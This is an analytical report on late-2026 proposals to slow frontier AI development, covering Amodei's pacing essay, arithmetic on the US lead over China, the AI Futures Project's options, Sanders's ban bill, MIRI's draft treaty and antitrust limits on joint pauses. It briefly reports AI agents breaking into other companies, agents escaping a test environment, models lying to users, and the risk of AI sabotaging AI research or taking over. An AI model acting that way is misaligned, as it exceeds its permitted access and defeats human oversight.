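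In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that shifting compute away from capabilities research from January 2027, with a cap of 15%, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Larsen, Dean and Lifland all write for the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and their view of what is enough depends on how hard they think alignment is. Still, their suggestion shows that a year could be worth having even if alignment research made little progress.

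The value of a delay also depends on when companies take it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early, since researchers could have learned little from the models of that time. By the same logic, a month spent studying the models of late 2027 should be worth more than a month spent on those of 2026, so companies that can delay only briefly should save the delay for later. Westover argues against waiting, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. There is little room to wait if Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months is even roughly right, but if it is much too early, companies that slow down now could use up their limited delay on less informative models.

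The proposal assumes that companies will use the time gained by slowing down to work on safety. Amodei warns that pacing must not become "an empty exercise", and he says Anthropic will redouble its efforts on safety and alignment. That promise is hard to check without figures for staff or compute.

### How long a lead would last

Amodei concedes that there is a limit to how much democracies can slow down on their own. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

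Let *L* be the American companies' lead over Chinese companies, in months of progress at normal speed. American companies move at speed *p* and Chinese companies at speed *q*, where normal speed is 1. The lead shrinks by *q* − *p* every month, so it lasts *L*/(*q* − *p*) months. Suppose the lead is 6 months, and American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at normal speed. The lead then lasts 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

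This gives safety researchers only 6 extra months, because American companies would still make 6 months' worth of progress during those 12 months and so reach any later level of capability 6 months behind schedule. Slowing down more sharply does not increase the delay. At a quarter of normal speed the lead would last 8 months, and with a complete stop it would last 6, but the delay would be 6 months in both cases. As long as China keeps its normal speed, the delay can never exceed the initial lead. With a lead of 6 months, democracies acting alone therefore cannot gain an extra year unless something slows China too.

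The AI Futures Project had argued in August that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. If their speed fell to 0.75, the lead would last 6/(0.75 − 0.5) = 24 months and the delay would double to 12 months. In general, if a share *s* of the American slowdown passes on to China, the delay is *L*/(1 − *s*), where *L* is the lead. In the table, the lead is still 6 months and the American speed is still 0.5.

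| Share of the slowdown that passes on to China | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 0.875 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half | 0.75 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 0.625 | 48 months | 24 months |

So Amodei's extra year requires half of the slowdown to pass on to China, and his second year requires three quarters. The AI Futures Project is right that an American slowdown would also slow China, but these are large shares, and the effect would be gradual. Chinese companies could keep distilling from models that American companies had already released, and would run short of things to copy only as they caught up.

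Suppose Chinese companies could work at three quarters of normal speed without copying anyone, copying supplied the remaining quarter when the gap was 6 months, and this help shrank in proportion to the gap. The American lead would then last about 17 months instead of 24, and the delay would be a little over 8 months. The most important unknown is how fast Chinese companies could move with nothing left to copy. If that speed is lower than the reduced American speed, they will never overtake, and the limit that Amodei concedes disappears. If it is close to normal speed, the AI Futures Project's reply adds little.

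Theft of an American company's newest model would also wipe out much of the lead at once, so a company that slows down without protecting its models could lose the time it hoped to gain. A slowdown could encourage Beijing to invest more. If the speed of Chinese development rose to 1.25, the lead would last 8 months and the delay would be only 4 months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, gives reason to doubt the formula's treatment of the lead as a single number. He asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why model quality should be decisive when manufacturing, energy and engineering talent also matter. If a slightly better model does not bring military dominance, then losing a lead of a few months is less dangerous than Amodei assumes, and democracies could safely slow down for longer. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United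 States cannot simply stop while China continues.

Amodei also writes that a coordinated strategy would provide the time for alignment work without sacrificing the United States' lead. If he means that the lead must not shrink at all, China would have to slow down as much as the United States, which probably requires an agreement. If he means only that the United States must stay ahead, it still needs some margin for error, and a margin of 3 months would halve every delay in the table.

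### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and the heads of three rival companies or their AI divisions had endorsed it by the evening, according to Berkowitz:

- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. He did not promise to do anything.
- Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". He committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access and said that there would be "more to share soon", according to the text in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the frontier*. He did not commit OpenAI to any particular speed.
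- Demis Hassabis, who by then chaired Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed "working through". He made no commitment on Google's behalf.

Musk's support was the most surprising. He had stayed out of the July statement but had signed the 2023 letter, so Berkowitz is only partly right that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. His endorsement weakens the prediction that he would never agree to slow down, though a three-word social media post is weak evidence of what his company would do.

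Altman's post matters more because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps the promise. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying the listing could reduce pressure on the company to grow quickly, but it does not limit the training of new models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let inspectors in, but none of the four companies had promised to delay training its next model. Berkowitz therefore overstated the day's events in writing that industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined the supporters, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

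## Plans that spell out how a slowdown would be enforced

Amodei's September outline set no limit on the speed of AI development and no penalty for exceeding one, but other plans are more specific. The mildest comes from the AI Futures Project, which in August 2026 offered American regulators four ways to slow companies down. In September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the most advanced AI development and ban superintelligence in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most severe plan, a draft treaty that would stop such work worldwide.

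To compare the plans, suppose that in January 2027 an American company wants to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, the calculations that chips perform. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run will occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The company owns 100,000 chips and wants the new model to start helping with the next one immediately.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

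Lifland and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project worked out their options in about a week and call them tentative. The group would generally start with the simplest option and move to better but more demanding ones as regulators became able to run them.

The simplest plan is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running finished models, for outside customers. Inspectors would then only need to check what the chips were doing and would not have to judge anyone's research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. A company could evade the pause by training on chips it had not declared. It could also prepare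 for the end of the pause, for instance by saving customers' conversations as training data, and so might quickly recover some of the lost progress. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

Compute quotas would let some training resume. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute for inference for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. The company would also have to publish all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so rivals could copy improvements it made to its models with that share. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether an experiment served safety or capabilities, which is often hard to tell.

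This solves much of the classification problem, but the rivals include Chinese companies, so a careless or dishonest American company could help them catch up. The other quota also has a gap, because a company could sell inference to a friendly firm that used it for AI research, and that firm would formally count as an outside customer.

Quotas also limit the share of its chips a company can use, rather than the number. The imaginary company could put only 5,000 chips into the new model, so the run would take about 19 months instead of three. A company with 640,000 chips could still finish in three months. The rule would restrain the largest companies least, and it would weaken every year as they bought more chips. Lifland and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models with a combined score, such as the Epoch Capabilities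 Index, and adjust the quotas accordingly. They want some of the tests to be private so that the score is harder to game.

Instead of quotas, regulators could impose a waiting period of perhaps nine months before a company may use a new model for AI research. At the recent growth rate of METR's task-length estimates, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. The rule would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the point at which AI systems become able to sabotage AI research and align their successors to themselves.

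A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers often keep refining a model after its release, and a company could present a much stronger version as a small update to an old one. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without feedback from real use, but this objection seems weaker because the rule would still allow companies to sell the new model. Auditors would also have to recognise when staff broke the rule by using a model for AI research, which may be hard when staff also use it to answer emails.

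The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would act on their estimates. A company with good evidence of safety could move faster, and companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if governments can run it well, but concede that its subjectivity leaves more room for malice and incompetence.

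Their example of a limit is an existential risk of less than 1% per month. A constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, or about 38% if each of four companies had its own allowance. A government would want a much lower figure for a lasting rule, but no assessor today can measure risk that precisely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. If companies could choose their own assessors, they could look for lenient ones.

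All the options except perhaps the full pause depend on auditors whom a company cannot send away, so they would need a law that protects the auditors' access. Anthropic gives METR access only voluntarily.

### How "AI 2040: Plan A" differs

A month before it published its domestic options, the group published an international plan written as a scenario. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin. In the scenario, American officials are losing control of events but will not slow down alone because their analysts insist that China would continue.

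Plan A and the August post differ mainly in the order of events. In Plan A, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. By August the group thought it might be better to start with domestic rules and expand from there, partly because an American slowdown would also slow China. The domestic options are also less ambitious. Plan A includes a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading AI's power widely, whereas the August post mostly covers rules a government could introduce quickly.

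The economy would still change quickly under Plan A. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, told Semafor. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with him, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

One reader's critique, *AI 2040 Plan A*, objects that the plan leaves some dangerous research free to continue, and points to the much tighter controls on what nuclear weapons experts may share. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* takes nearly the opposite view of publication, arguing that openness would let people learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. Which view is right depends on what is published. Publishing evidence that a model deceives its users probably helps everyone, but publishing a way to train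 models with less compute weakens any limit on compute.

### Sanders's forced pause and permanent ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thinks pacing is not enough. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), he argued that a driver heading for a cliff should brake hard rather than slow down a little. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

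The bill contains a pause and a ban. The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

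The pause has no fixed length. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post estimated that American agencies routinely take 12 to 24 months to write a major rule. Congress would have to create and fund this department first, so the pause could easily last two years. A president who opposed advanced AI could prolong it by leaving the department's jobs unfilled, and one who opposed the pause could end it early with a few weak rules.

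The ban on superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill would be permanent. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill itself, three weeks later, required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Even the narrower wording is very unclear, because some of today's models might already qualify if "human performance" means a typical person's performance, but not if it means the best experts'.

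The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify one's own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Roll Call says the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because current models already lie to their users at times, as Scher and colleagues note, so a ban, if read strictly, could outlaw products that millions of people use. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

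Under the bill announced in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, people who violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The announcement compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their models became too capable for their safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment but dropped it in February. Sanders's office says that none of them took meaningful steps to act on these commitments. OpenAI did pause training in July, but only after its agents had broken into other companies.

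The ban resembles the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. In an earlier bill, introduced in March 2026, Sanders proposed stopping the construction of new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. That bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), opens by citing the statement, the 2023 letter and warnings from AI scientists and chief executives, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

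Unlike the statement, the September bill includes a legal definition, an agency and penalties. The statement would lift its ban on superintelligence given scientific consensus and public support, but under the bill superintelligence would remain illegal even then, unless Congress changed the law. The bill's definition also seems broader, since a system need not exceed human performance greatly or in nearly every field.

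Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. In the same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

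### The draft treaty

The treaty would extend a halt to every country that the United States and China could persuade or pressure into joining. These two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. On the assumptions above, the upper limit corresponds to about 320 chips running for 90 days, and the lower limit to about three chips over the same period. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so no one could lawfully train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models.

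Enforcement would start with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing ones, governments would move them into monitored facilities, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. At each facility, monitors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would enforce this ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and carrying out other checks. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt their projects, which could presumably mean sabotage or military force.

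Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. The treaty would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the current course does. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they have drawn up a version that governments could introduce in stages.

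### The imaginary run under each plan

| Plan | What happens to the run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: full pause | The company cannot start. All 100,000 chips serve customers. |
| AI Futures Project: compute quotas | The company can use only 5,000 chips, so the run takes about 19 months. |
| AI Futures Project: waiting period | The run ends on schedule around 1 April 2027. The company can sell the model but cannot use it for AI research until January 2028. |
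| AI Futures Project: risk limit | The company can proceed only if assessors put its risk below the limit. |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The company can proceed only as far as the joint American and Chinese rules allow. |
| Sanders's bill | The run is illegal until the new department has its staff and rules. The company then needs a charter, and the model remains illegal if it counts as superintelligence. |
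| Draft treaty | The run is illegal in every member country, at 100 times the limit. |

The company could try to avoid the rules by training a smaller model. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would be half the size that triggers Sanders's pause and would take about a month on the 5,000 chips that the quotas leave free. It would still be five times the treaty's limit.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

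A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capability from the same number of operations. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 9 × 10²⁴, more than DeepSeek-R1's training used. To keep capabilities constant, the treaty's members would have to cut the upper limit to a third of its value each year. After about four years, the upper limit would fall to the present lower limit of 10²².

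Cheaper chips let more people afford 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors have more places to watch. The lower price does not change what that many operations can produce.

Scher and colleagues reply that the limits should start low and that the treaty's members can change them later. They also rely on the ban on algorithmic research, and evidence from Barnett, who helped write the treaty, suggests that they need it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. For those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, but he concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to hold back such innovation.

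The AI Futures Project would instead measure the models themselves and tighten the quotas when capabilities grow too fast. This copes better with surprises, but regulators would learn of a breakthrough only after someone had used it. Sanders's limit has the same weakness as the treaty's limit, although the weakness matters less if the pause lasts only a year or two.

Developers can also improve results without a larger training run by letting a finished model compute for longer. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warns that this shift towards inference could profoundly affect AI governance, and Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examines the problem for MIRI's treaty. The treaty's monitors would see how people used the chips, so they could in principle restrict inference as well, but this would be much more intrusive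 because it would affect ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project's quotas push compute towards inference, on the theory that customers will mostly use it for something other than building stronger AI.

### Hidden chips

A country or company could also train in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies make them, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Inspectors could combine sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, intelligence and whistleblower tips.

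This is a good answer for frontier models at today's efficiency, because someone who wanted to finish the imaginary run within a year would have to hide about 8,000 chips. It is weaker for runs just above the treaty's limit, which need only about 320 chips for 90 days, though those runs would produce much less capable models. That gap in capability narrows if algorithms keep improving. If efficiency triples every year, 320 hidden chips could in four years do the work of about 26,000 today. The limit on chips therefore gives only temporary protection, and the treaty's success over decades depends on the research ban, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

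### Legal authority and the timing of a slowdown

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One commenter objected that no existing law mentions compute quotas or limits on training, so the president would have to rely on emergency powers or on the Defense Production Act, which Congress designed to make factories produce more. The commenter added that the courts might well refuse to allow this, and estimated that passing a law, setting up an agency and writing rules would take four to six years in total.

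Another commenter answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the government had already held back models in 2026 without a specific law. Both points are correct, but they apply best to the full pause, because an official can order a company to stop at short notice. Quotas and risk limits need trained auditors, measurements and probably a statute that survives a lawsuit. The group itself says preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective.

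Sanders's bill would provide the missing authority, but some in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied, according to Roll Call, that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address foreign competition. To address that, the bill requires efforts to reach agreements abroad, but other governments may not sign them. Scher and colleagues, who want a much stricter halt than Sanders does, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

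The plans also differ on whether to wait for clearer evidence of danger. IFP, a Washington think tank, stresses that slower progress could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. It proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research in advance and shifting resources away from that research only when a company crosses one. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so a threshold could easily be too high. They also warn that a treaty will become harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because chips will spread to more places and more companies will learn to make them.

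## Whether rival companies may lawfully agree to slow down

Sanders's bill, the draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's options all rely on governments to impose a slowdown. Companies could also try to agree on one themselves, as the second step of Amodei's September plan proposes, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means a company that has fixed prices can't defend itself by arguing that the agreement was justified.

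The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law for the federal government. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

### How a court might classify a joint pause

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wrote *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June 2026. He starts with output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, develop or sell. Courts ordinarily treat these as illegal per se. A joint pause fits that description because rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell certain models. A court might therefore condemn it without asking whether the danger it was meant to address was real.

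The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions. Felstead takes the rule from a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football broadcasts, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. The Court applied the rule of reason there because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some restrictions. AI companies would struggle to use this exception, since each can build and sell models without its rivals' cooperation.

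Felstead then argues that the companies could lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The case for pacing is similar because it also rests on the claim that competition makes companies careless.

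Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. The companies could also argue that a delay would give customers a better product. That argument suits a short delay to fix a known flaw but is much weaker for a long delay meant to prevent a loss of control. A company's lawyers would also have to consider the years of litigation it could take to learn whether the court agreed.

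### Why an effective pause carries more legal risk

Felstead applies this analysis to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
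- If the companies sign a pausing agreement, a court may well treat it as an output restriction.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties to make slowing down worthwhile, so they would probably break any private pact loose enough to be lawful.

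Hosting embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, should be much safer legally because each company can make its own arrangement. It would be riskier if a bad report on one company obliged the other to stop.

Even a promise that one company makes alone can lead to an agreement with a rival. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, cites OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence first. Assisting the project would presumably require its agreement, although OpenAI could stop competing on its own.

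### Four ways to slow down or cooperate

| Act | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company slows down alone | Low | There is no agreement with a rival. |
| Companies share safety data | Low to moderate | Shared data can improve everyone's products but can also reveal commercial plans. |
| Companies adopt a common testing standard | Low to moderate | A standard can make products safer but can also exclude smaller rivals. |
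| Companies agree on a delay of fixed length | High | The agreement directly limits what they develop and sell. |

A company that slows down alone is safest if it has its own reasons and can show them. OpenAI's training pause in July, for example, followed a security incident at the company. If several companies slow down at about the same time, a court may infer that they agreed to do so. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors without direct evidence of an agreement. Each distributor had received the same proposal, knew that its rivals had received it too, and followed it.

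The legal risk of sharing safety data depends largely on what the companies share. A report on how agents escaped a test environment helps rivals secure their own. Sharing a forecast of when the next model will be ready is riskier, because it helps rivals decide how fast they need to move. The legal risk has not stopped all cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an existing voluntary arrangement for sharing information among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

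Still, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they used only publicly released models. Felstead suggests they may have feared regulators' attention. They may equally have wanted to protect trade secrets.

A testing standard is legally safer if it specifies how companies should test than if it specifies how long they should wait, though a test that no new model could pass for a year would amount to a one-year delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from antitrust experts. One thinks a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under current law. Another warns that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

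An openly agreed delay of fixed length would be the hardest to defend legally, harder even than a pause triggered by a failed test, because the companies could not point to a particular danger that explained its length. Unfortunately, a fixed date is also much easier to verify than a judgement about safety.

The distinction between joint research and delay also matters in EU competition law, which Felstead's longer paper discusses briefly. He quotes an EU regulation under which joint research is expected to benefit consumers through better products, lower prices or quicker launches. That reasoning supports shared safety research but not an agreement to launch later.

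### The lawsuit over Amodei's essay

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers nationwide, but no court had certified the case as a class action by early October.

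Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they would not need to if the court applied the per se rule.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' comments on antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that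 the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

The request is weak evidence, because a cautious company might want legal certainty before doing something lawful. The public replies are not much stronger, since none sets a speed or a date. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows direct contact between rivals, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay anything.

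So the plaintiffs may well lose, but the case still supports Felstead's warning about private litigation, because customers took less than a week to sue over an essay and some social media posts. A signed agreement would give them much stronger evidence.

### Lawyers who see more room for cooperation

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He points to several existing legal avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He and Felstead disagree less than they seem to, because Felstead also thinks that many safety collaborations could survive a legal challenge. Felstead's strongest warning is about the coordinated pause.

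The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its experts about rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle "the current need for legitimate cooperation". If such cooperation includes a pause, this expert is more optimistic than Felstead.

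Another expert shared Felstead's concern about the engineers' case. This expert wrote that courts and agencies are arguably not allowed to offset harm to competition with unrelated benefits such as safety, and that doing so would invite them to consider many other political goals.

### What it would take to get permission

The quickest route is guidance from the enforcement agencies. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say how they view a specific plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion.

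Federal officials could issue guidance without a vote in Congress, but companies would mainly learn from it what those officials intend to do. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the *Buist* case. Amodei's "narrow waiver" would have the same weakness unless a statute gave it wider force.

Congress could exempt agreements to slow AI development from antitrust law. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. He would make the process transparent, temporary and open to review.

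A second model is a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a similar exemption in July 2026 for AI companies that share threat information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports another legislative attempt in September. An exemption limited to threat information would make sharing safety data less risky, but it would not let companies agree on a delay.

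The third route is a government mandate, such as the one in Sanders's bill. If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

Companies may also lobby together for a mandate. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint lobbying does not generally violate the Sherman Act, even when the law the companies want would reduce competition. Because the July statement asked the government for help, it carried much less antitrust risk than a private pact would.

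### The dispute over a waiver

David Sacks argued in September that the companies could slow down voluntarily but should not expect an antitrust waiver. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said they did not need Washington's permission. He suspected that they wanted to protect themselves from competition. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) made the same complaint more bluntly: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

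Sacks is right about a company that slows down by itself. But his advice does not help companies that will slow down only if their rivals do, and companies that followed it together would risk another lawsuit like *Buist*. He had also left the administration, so he could not decide whether anyone got a waiver.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who has real authority over antitrust, was just as sceptical. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that regulation could keep out new competitors, while the exemption would remove another check on existing companies. He was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that Trump would set federal AI policy.

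As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may favour clear guidance on cooperation while opposing an exemption.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division would handle a business review. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct oversight of the division in the summer, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

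Law360 describes that request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Either the companies asked for more in their meetings with officials than he did in his essay, or the two sides describe the same request differently. An official could reasonably allow conversations about safety but not an agreement to delay development.

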